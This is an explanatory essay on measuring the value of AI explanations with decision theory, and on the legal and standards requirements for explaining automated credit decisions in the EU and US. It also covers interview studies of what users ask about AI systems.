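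Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, criticises experiments that give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Suppose researchers tell the doctor that skipping a biopsy scores 0.5 and show her the explanation about the edge. She does a biopsy on groups 1 and 2. If the researchers then give her 0.8 for each skipped biopsy, her average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.75, which is below the baseline of 0.8. They would conclude that the explanation did harm, although she used it to make the best decisions under the rule they gave her.

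If people can't agree on the scores, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest finding the lowest value across a whole class of scoring rules. Across every possible score for no biopsy, the lowest value here is 0, because nobody should have a biopsy if it is harmful enough. A hospital would get a more useful answer by agreeing on a range for that score. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, full information is worth at least 0.075.

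### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

In Proposition 1 of the paper, an ideal reasoner is someone who knows exactly how signals relate to states and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If she already sees a model's inputs and prediction, an explanation calculated from them can't improve her decisions.

The explanation can't make an ideal reasoner worse off, because she can ignore it, or better off, because she could have calculated it herself. Any strategy that uses the inputs, the prediction and the explanation is therefore available to her without the explanation, so her best average score is the same either way, whatever her utility function. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s, which implies that processing a signal never makes it more useful to an ideal reasoner.

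The ideal doctor in the example scores 0.6, and an explanation that points out an irregular edge she can already see does not change her score. New data could raise it. If a perfect blood test showed which patients in group 2 had the disease, her average for that group would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and her overall average to 0.6625.

By the same reasoning, she has no use for the prediction either. If the model's only input is the patient's file, an ideal reasoner with that file could do at least as well without the model. The proposition therefore does not support giving people predictions without explanations.

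It also doesn't apply if the explanation draws on something the person can't see. A loan officer who sees only a score of −0.2 can learn about the missed payment from a feature attribution, and that might help even an ideal reasoner.

In every other case, an explanation of this kind can help only someone whose reasoning is limited. For example, most people learn something from being told that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but an unlimited reasoner would not, because the number determines its factors. Information theory has the same puzzle, because its classical results imply that processing data can't add information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. Under this definition, computation can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives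 the example of AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human, but by the classical measures learned almost nothing.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several kinds of limited reasoner. One works with a blurred version of the inputs, as when a tired doctor overlooks the edge of a lump. An explanation that draws attention to the edge may help her see it. Another reasoner has accurate beliefs but makes mistakes in acting on them, perhaps for lack of time. Comparing the model's reasons with their own may help this reasoner judge whether the prediction is right.

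Someone who doesn't know how the inputs relate to the disease can't make that comparison. A patient without medical knowledge who learns that an irregular edge raised her risk score can't tell whether it should have. She would need information about the state itself, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) concludes that unless we assume people bring some intuitions of their own, as the doctors who spotted the asthma rule did, explanations may teach them how the model decides, but not what the right answer is or when the model is wrong.

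### What an explanation could add and what it does add

The framework has three measures of value. The **theoretic value** is the benchmark with full information minus the baseline, which is 0.1 in the biopsy example. It measures how much there is to gain from knowing about individual patients and doesn't depend on the explanation, so researchers can calculate it before they recruit anyone. If it is close to zero, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

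The **human-complementary value** also accounts for what people already know. Researchers first collect the decisions people make without the explanation. They then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do if she saw only those decisions, and how much better she would do if she also saw the inputs.

Suppose a doctor does a biopsy on everyone with a family history. An ideal reasoner can infer from her decisions which patients have a family history, but that information has no value here, so the human-complementary value is still 0.1. If she had done biopsies only on group 1, the human-complementary value would be 0.

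The **behavioural value** is the change in people's actual scores when they get the explanation, and measuring it takes an experiment. The doctor who goes by family history scores 0.5. What happens when she sees the explanation about the edge depends on how she uses it:

| Who has a biopsy after she sees the explanation | Average score | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|
| Only patients with both signs | 0.6 | +0.1 |
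| Patients with either sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone, because the explanation alarmed her | 0.4 | −0.1 |

One weakness of the human-complementary value is that it measures how much information a person's decisions contain, not how good they are. Suppose a doctor does biopsies on everyone except group 1. She scores 0.3, but an ideal reasoner could identify group 1 from her decisions and score 0.6. The human-complementary value is therefore 0, although a good explanation could raise her score to 0.6. The behavioural value would then be 0.3, three times the theoretic value. Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that this can happen when people start out below the baseline. Before dropping a task because its human-complementary value is low, researchers should check whether people are using the information badly.

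In one of the paper's examples, people estimate house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. Knowing these facts would reduce an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. If she already had people's estimates, the facts would reduce her error by only 9 points. So people had already used much of the information, and an explanation could help them less than the theoretic value suggests.

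### Tests on houses, chest radiographs and a toxic model

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested related ideas on 421 people in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses from six facts about each house, then revised the estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers disguised two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

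Participants saw no explanation, a SHAP feature attribution, or the same attribution with highlights on the features where the model had information that people's estimates lacked. With the model that used all six facts, the reductions in average error were:

| Explanation | Reduction in error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
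| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The prediction accounted for most of the improvement, and plain SHAP added nothing detectable. The highlights added about one point. With the other model, which had less to offer people, the highlighted version reduced the error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three conditions, so the highlights probably did some harm. Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they created the information gap themselves by disguising the two facts. It's good evidence that an explanation can help by directing people to information they lack, but it doesn't show how often real professionals lack information a model could supply.

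The same researchers applied the framework to chest radiographs. They trained five image models on 12,228 radiographs to predict signs of heart trouble, which they defined by two blood tests. Each model and the radiologists' written reports contained useful information that the other lacked. VisionTransformer added slightly more to the reports than the other models did. But the radiologists hadn't written their reports to predict the blood test results, so they may have seen some of the missing information and had no reason to mention it.

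Guo, Ustun and Hullman also use chest radiographs and the two blood tests, with the biopsy scores from the example above. Their explanations include LIME, SHAP and similar past cases. They infer the human decisions by applying rules to labels from radiology reports, so these data can show how much an explanation might add, but not how doctors would respond to one.

In deepfake detection, people failed to use much of the information in a model's predictions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who tried to tell genuine videos from fakes. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their final judgements contained only about 30%. They could have gained a good deal from knowing when to follow the model.

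The other demonstration concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor sees a prompt and one model's continuation, then decides whether to flag the model as toxic. The state is which model wrote the text, and a correct decision scores 1. The explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. The auditor reads short descriptions of the one to five most important patterns.

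The language model Qwen3-14B both wrote the descriptions and acted as the auditor, and no people took part. Any improvement would therefore show that the descriptions were useful to the model that wrote them. Human auditors might do better or worse.

The audit also shows that the limit on an explanation's value has to account for information inside the model. Hullman argues that the information in a model's inputs and outputs sets this limit. If both models continue a prompt with "Thank you" but their internal activity differs, the activity patterns could identify the model under audit when the text can't, provided they come from that model. An auditor who sees only the text couldn't calculate this explanation, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover her.

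### Which purposes have a true state

Several purposes fit the framework well. The rows on debugging and auditing follow examples in the paper:

| Purpose | State | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a loan next time | Whether the bank would approve after a given change | Which change to make, if any | Value of the loan minus the cost of the change |
| Debug a model | The correct outputs for new cases | Choose a revised model | Its accuracy on those cases |
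| Audit a model | Which bias was in the training data | Name a bias | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Correct a record | Whether the missed payment happened | Appeal or accept the refusal | Chance of a correction minus the trouble of appealing |

In each row, someone is unsure of a fact and has more than one possible action. If she already knows the fact, or would do the same whatever she learned, the explanation has no value in this sense. Even the best explanation would therefore have zero value for someone who is merely curious about a refusal. Hullman offers a way to include beliefs by treating a stated probability as the action and scoring it against the truth. That could work for a scientist, provided somebody eventually finds out the right answer.

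Often nobody knows the relevant state, or the records measure a different one. In the invented hospital, 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia died in intensive care, and 20% would have died at home. A model predicts 5%. A doctor reads the explanation, recognises the problem and raises the estimate to 20%. If researchers score both estimates by squared error on the old records, the model's average error is 0.0475 and the doctor's is 0.07. The explanation therefore gets a negative behavioural value, even though it prompted the correction the hospital needed. This happens because the relevant state is whether a patient would die at home, which the records don't contain. This is a serious limit, because the strongest argument for explanations concerns cases where the formal problem is wrong.

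The formal account only partly fits contesting a decision. Researchers can look up whether the applicant missed a payment, but there is no fact to score her against on whether one missed payment should cancel out €12,500 of income. The bank and the applicant may also want different things from the explanation, so someone has to choose whose utility counts. For example, an explanation could be valuable to the bank because it makes her less likely to appeal.

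Readers of Hullman's post raised similar objections. One imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would have made their decisions worse as measured by later regret, but they may have chosen well by their own values. The same reader argued that subjecting people to a black box is at least slightly disrespectful, and that an explanation might partly repair this. Another reader pointed out that a radiologist responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse an accurate tool that she can't review.

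Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem leaves something out. Such an account can cover the radiologist, by including her liability in the utility, and perhaps the student, if somebody can find out what she values. A duty to give reasons is harder to include. The bank may owe the applicant an explanation even if she has already borrowed elsewhere and will do nothing with it. Adding a fixed bonus to the utility whenever the bank explains itself would reward bad explanations as much as good ones. To know which reasons would satisfy the duty, somebody has to decide what the bank owes her, and they can't decide that by measuring how much explanations improve decisions.

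## Laws and standards that require an explanation

Legislatures and courts have decided part of what a bank must explain to an applicant it refuses. Their decisions show which situations a society considers serious enough to require an explanation. The wording of a law is weaker evidence of what people need, because lawmakers also have to bargain over costs and trade secrets.

Three laws are especially relevant when a lender refuses credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 2018, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The United States passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974.

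| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who gets the explanation | What it must contain | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | A company obtains personal data for use in automated decisions | The person the data describe | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences | Fair and transparent use of data |
| GDPR, Article 15 | That person asks | The same person | The same, including an explanation of the result | Checking the data and contesting the decision |
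| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or rights | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Exercising her rights |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, by whatever method | The applicant | The specific principal reasons | Deterring discrimination, informing applicants and correcting mistakes |

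The GDPR duties are tied to Article 22, which covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involved. If a loan officer makes the real decision, these duties may not apply, although the applicant has just as much reason to want an explanation.

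### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation, relying on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". They argued that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, for example whether the model is less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants.

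Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give at any time, from an explanation of a specific decision, which it can give only afterwards. They thought the regulation guaranteed only the first, for four reasons:

1. Only recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone on their own.
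2. Article 22(3) lists the binding safeguards, which are human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. The European Parliament had proposed adding an explanation, but the final text left it out.
3. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can require only general information.
4. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it presumably requires the same information even when someone asks after the decision.

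An EU directive from 1995 gave people access to the logic of automated decisions, but in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a precedent for limiting that access when it ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA did not have to disclose its scoring formula.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is meaningful only if it helps the person exercise her rights. They also argued that a general explanation can reveal the reasons for a specific decision. This is true of a simple loan formula, since an applicant who has the formula can calculate her score from her own figures. It is less convincing for a random forest, because a general description of several hundred decision trees wouldn't tell her why the bank refused her.

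### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good.

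An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who said that she should receive at least:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula behind the score;
- the value the company assigned to her for each factor;
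- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check its account.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result in their own case. It argued mainly that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It also compared translations of the GDPR, in which the words for "meaningful" suggest that the information should be useful (Dutch and Portuguese), relevant (Romanian) or important (Spanish and Polish). The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

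Goodman and Flaxman were therefore correct that a right to an explanation exists. Article 22(3) doesn't mention it, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out, but the Court found it in Article 15 and used recital 71 to help interpret that article. This undermines Wachter and colleagues' fourth reason in particular.

The Court did not require the explanation to include everything on the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot avoid the duty to explain by saying that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

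The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that people must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them, but the corresponding paragraph in the English version of the judgment mentions only which data. A list of inputs still wouldn't be enough, because the judgment elsewhere requires an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied.

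If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep its general rule against access in such cases. A judge may receive the formula while the customer receives a summary. This makes sense because the judge has to check the company's claims, and the customer has to decide whether to object.

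CK can use her right of access to find out whether the company has the wrong date of birth. The Court requires the explanation to be faithful, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who receives it can verify this. CK can't easily find out whether a plausible summary describes the real scoring procedure, because that might require the formula or other customers' scores, so she depends on somebody else to check.

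### To understand, contest or alter a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in their 2017 paper on counterfactual explanations, give three aims for explaining a decision to the person affected:

- to help her **understand** why the company reached it;
- to give her grounds to **contest** it;
- to show her what she could **alter** to get the result she wants, assuming the model stays the same.

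They found only limited support for these aims in the GDPR, so they proposed that companies voluntarily provide "unconditional" counterfactual explanations. Companies would explain both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when a human had taken part in the decision or its effects were minor.

The Court based the right to an explanation mainly on the second aim, but the kind of explanation it suggested often suits the third better. The following table shows how four sentences would help CK. The first three are invented, and the last is close to what Dun & Bradstreet told her.

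| What the company tells her | Understand | Contest | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You would have passed if you had been ten years older." | Shows that age made a difference | May support a complaint about age discrimination | Useless |
| "You would have passed if you had owed €500 less." | Shows that debt made a difference | Helps only if the debt is wrong or should not count | Gives her a target |
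| "Our records show an unpaid bill from March." | Identifies something that counted against her, but not how much | Useful if she has a receipt | Paying the bill may or may not be enough |
| "We gave your data equal weighting." | Explains very little | Gives her nothing to check | Useless |

The first three sentences could all be true of the same refusal. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could give the one about debt and leave out the one about age. CK would then get useful advice but not her best ground for an appeal. A single counterfactual can therefore be accurate and still not serve the purpose on which the Court based the right.

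The advice about debt might also be easy to misunderstand. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that people need to know the range of cases over which an explanation holds. They borrow Tim Miller's example of identifying a bee by its six legs and four wings. Someone who learns that the creature has only three wings may assume it has lost one and still call it a bee, but if it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She can't infer the effect of two missing wings from the effect of one, and a model's response to a small change in someone's debt may be an equally poor guide to its response to a large one.

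### Article 86 and the missing list of high-risk systems

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fills a gap in the GDPR because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions that an organisation using an AI system (a "deployer") bases on the system's output. The system must be high-risk and listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes the Annex III entry on critical infrastructure. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation, so it may mainly apply where a person makes the final decision.

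Article 86 also differs in what the explanation must contain. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer sees a low score, checks the applicant's payslips and then refuses her, a feature attribution for the score would leave out the officer's part. The bank would also have to say how much weight he gave the score. Article 86 does not explicitly require the bank to explain how the model calculated it.

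It is difficult to say whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, but it kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and did not amend Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the Omnibus postpones particular obligations rather than the whole Act. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

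But the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Those sections include Article 6(2), which classifies the listed systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally "high-risk" until then, so nobody can invoke Article 86 against the bank. An applicant could reply that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to delay the right. The bank's argument seems stronger on the wording, but the Omnibus doesn't explicitly settle the question.

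Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally covers a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps using an unchanged model from 2026 might owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

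The Omnibus gives practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and companies faced higher compliance costs than expected. These reasons do not imply that applicants need an explanation any less before December 2027, when organisations must start meeting the duty.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders must usually send an "adverse action" notice when they refuse a credit application. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

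When Congress extended the duty to give reasons in 1976, the Senate committee wrote in its report that it expected lenders who had to explain themselves to be less likely to discriminate. It also expected applicants to learn where their credit was weak, and to be able to correct a mistake if the lender had relied on wrong information. These expectations include all three of the aims that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell later listed. They explain why Congress wanted the notices, but they don't show that the notices would achieve these aims.

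Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a notice of credit denial doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. She can check whether the lender has her address history right, but she can't tell how long she would have to wait before applying again.

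A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with a debt ratio of 0.35" has the opposite weakness. It gives the applicant an exact target but may leave out her missed payment. If the missed payment was a principal reason for the denial, American rules require the lender to disclose it. The counterfactual could therefore follow the Court of Justice's suggestion well but still be an inadequate notice in the United States.

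The commentary also allows different methods for choosing the reasons, even if they produce different ones. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the first comparison makes income the main reason. Suppose people who only just passed earn €30,000 on average, with 0.6 missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.43. Compared with them, she loses 0.20 points on missed payments, 0.04 on debt and nothing on income, so missed payments become the main reason.

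The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers these rules, issued two circulars about applying them to complex models. In the first, in 2022, it said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those didn't reflect the real ones. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

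Neither circular is still in effect as guidance. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The withdrawal may not be final, because the CFPB is still reviewing which documents to keep, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

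The agency's decision did not repeal the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the requirement in Regulation B to give specific reasons. The list of withdrawn documents includes neither the regulation nor its official commentary. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the CFPB did not dispute the content of the withdrawn documents. Lenders still have to explain refusals by complex models, but they have less advice from the agency on how to do it, and applicants can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current position.

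### Standards for different audiences

Standards and official guidance give more detail than laws do about who needs what kind of explanation. They are usually voluntary, although a regulator or a customer may expect a company to follow them.

IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from an international engineering association, distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise its scale for end users:

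| Level | What an end user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs and situation |

A refused loan applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups. The loan officer is the end user, and calling the applicant a bystander would understate her part in the decision. The scale also places "what if?" above "why?", although an applicant who wants to correct a false record may care much more about why. A higher level offers more kinds of information, which helps when comparing systems, but its explanation isn't necessarily better for her purpose.

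The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles in 2021:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

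These principles separate requirements that companies could otherwise confuse. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting arguably met the first principle, but it was not meaningful to CK. The last principle helps when a model is given an unfamiliar case, but it wouldn't reliably have exposed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, because the hospital records included asthma patients and a model could have made confident predictions about them for the wrong reason. An earlier NIST draft, from 2020, also grouped explanations by purpose: benefiting users, gaining acceptance in society, complying with regulations, developing the system and benefiting its owner.

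The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published joint guidance in 2020 that classifies explanations by their content. Applied to the bank, its six types would answer these questions:

| Type | What the applicant could ask |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the bank refuse me? |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review my case? |
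| Data | Which data about me did the bank use, and how? |
| Fairness | What did the bank do to avoid bias, and did it treat me fairly? |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable is the system? |
| Impact | How did the bank consider the effects on me and on society? |

The guidance also distinguishes explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of how an organisation designed and managed the system. It recommends choosing among them based on the field, the possible impact, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. This gives a bank a better starting point than a general instruction to "explain the model", because only some of the six questions are about what happens inside the model. For example, an applicant can't learn from feature attributions whom to contact for a review.

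The PLEAD project in Britain starts with requirements and works towards explanations. In 2022, Niko Tsakalakis and colleagues published a taxonomy that uses nine dimensions to classify the explanations that laws, company policies or business needs call for. They also published a machine-readable version so that software can help an organisation manage its explanations and check its compliance. They describe explanations as "detective controls", meaning they can help expose a breach after it happens. Such software could stop a bank from forgetting a required notice, but a correctly classified notice can still confuse the person who reads it.

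Winikoff and colleagues consider existing standards too general to guide developers. Their own scoresheet covers how reliable the explanations are and how the developers know this. It also covers which kinds of question the system can answer, such as "why not?" and "how could I get a different result?", and whether an explanation indicates how far it generalises. A company choosing between two products could use the scoresheet to find one that answers the questions its staff or customers ask. The scoresheet records what a product offers, so the company would still have to find out whether people can use it.

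The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment tool for organisations, has just two questions about explanation: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand them. A bank that conducted these surveys would at least hear from people who receive its explanations. But if it surveyed only its loan officers, who are the system's users, it would learn nothing about what refused applicants understood.

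## Interviews and field studies of the people who ask

Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out what people want to know. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, considered observing people at work, but chose interviews because they could reach people in more industries that way. The evidence is therefore largely what people say about their own needs, and sometimes about other people's.

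### Questions about 16 IBM products

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 people at IBM who designed how users interact with AI products. Most of their 16 products supported decisions or analysis, in fields such as medical imaging and supply chains. Eleven of the 16 described their data or algorithm, and six explained individual decisions.

Liao and her colleagues treated every explanation as the answer to a question. Before the interviews, they drew up nine types of question from research on explanation methods and on what users of other software ask. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues matched each type with explanations that could answer it. For the refused loan, the nine types might look like this:

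| Type | A question at the bank | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model score people in general? | The formula, or the inputs that matter most |
| Why | Why did she score −0.2? | A feature attribution, or similar applicants with the same result |
| Why not | Why didn't she get the loan? | What she lacked, or typical approved applicants |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | A debt ratio of 0.35 |
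| How to still be this | What could change without altering the refusal? | Her income, as long as it stays below €35,000 and nothing else changes |
| What if | What if she had missed no payments? | A score of 0.3, so approval |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Error rates, and how uncertain this prediction is |
| Data | Which past loans did it learn from? | A description of the records and their gaps |
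| Output | What should the loan officer do with a −0.2? | Guidance on what the score means and how to use it |

The designers first listed the questions their users would ask, then went through cards showing the nine prepared types of question. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted these types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what experiences other users have had with it.

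Designers often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top, and these questions came up for every product. Users tended to ask them when the system surprised them and they wanted to know why it hadn't produced the result they expected. Many methods answer only "why". One designer of a sales tool described how LIME might attribute poor expected sales to a garment's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would do any better.

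Performance repeatedly ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers thought many users would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure and would check the system's work anyway. They wanted to tell users what kinds of mistake to expect. For example, a doctor who knows a system raises many false alarms to miss fewer tumours can use its warnings differently.

Only three of the 170 questions were about "what if" or "how to be that". This may be weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues recommend for people affected by a decision, because the designers were mostly describing professionals who use a system. Few commercial products offered counterfactuals, so users also may not have thought to ask for them. When the designers saw the cards, some quickly found uses for counterfactuals. A supply chain manager, for example, could change a recommended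 plan and see how the cost changed.

### Why the users wanted to know

The designers also described what users hoped to do with the answers. Liao and colleagues identified several objectives:

- **Get evidence for a decision.** If a system predicts a late delivery, a manager needs the reason. She can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.
- **Judge the system.** Users of a medical imaging tool wanted to know where it was likely to fail.
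- **Adapt to the system.** Some users wanted to know how a program extracted information from clinic notes so that they could write their notes differently.
- **Improve the system.** Some users could correct its data or tell it that it had misunderstood their situation.

Some designers also felt that they had an ethical responsibility to explain their products, whatever users did with the explanations.

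These objectives affected which explanation the designers preferred. One said that analysts of natural resources already reason by analogy, so similar past examples would help them more than an account of the algorithm's logic. Timing also mattered, since users asked about the training data when deciding whether to adopt a system and asked "why" when it later surprised them. This supports the idea that the best explanation depends on its purpose, but the evidence is only the opinion of experienced designers, and nobody compared how well the analysts worked with each kind of explanation.

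The study is also limited, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, because they asked designers at a single company what users want. A designer may remember a striking complaint better than a question users ask every day.

For the 2021 paper, Liao and colleagues joined a team building a model to predict events such as unplanned hospital stays. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, who asked 54 questions in total, between 3 and 12 each. The participant who asked 12 had worked extensively with AI systems, and the researchers noticed that such experience affected how many questions people came up with. People who ask fewer questions may therefore need just as much explanation.

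The participant with 12 questions wanted to know whether she could adjust a patient's care to reduce the risk. Liao and colleagues classified this as a "how to be that" question, for which their guide suggests counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual could seriously mislead her here. It might show that the predicted risk would be lower if the patient had made fewer insurance claims, but withholding care that leads to claims wouldn't make him healthier. She also asked what had worked for patients with similar risks, which is closer to what she needed to know, but answering that would still require a proper comparison of treatments.

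The nine types help designers find out what people are curious about, but designers still have to check whether a question is about the model or the world. The guide was based on surveys of explanation methods and feedback from five data scientists and researchers, not on tests of which answers users preferred. Liao and other colleagues studied those preferences in 2022.

### Explanations that stayed with the engineers

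In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations and found that most explanations went to the engineers who built the models. Companies, however, often talk about explaining decisions to the people affected.

About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped explanations would help them find out why a model failed on certain inputs, notice when new data began to differ from the training data, answer customers' complaints, and get models through internal audits. The other 30 or so described how their organisations had used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field.

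Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers received them in five cases, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one case each. None went to borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts a moderator had removed. At one organisation that supplied explanations to lenders, customer support staff could use them to tell applicants what had gone into a decision, but applicants did not see the explanations themselves.

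Two of the organisations wanted to offer explanations to the public but ran into difficulties. One hoped to use counterfactuals to help people correct errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. However, the audience in the list of uses is still the organisation's engineers, who could use the same calculations to compare the robustness of different models. The other wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their insurance premiums. The calculation took too long, and the most influential customers were often unusual ones who affected everybody's predictions, so a driver would have learned little about her own premium.

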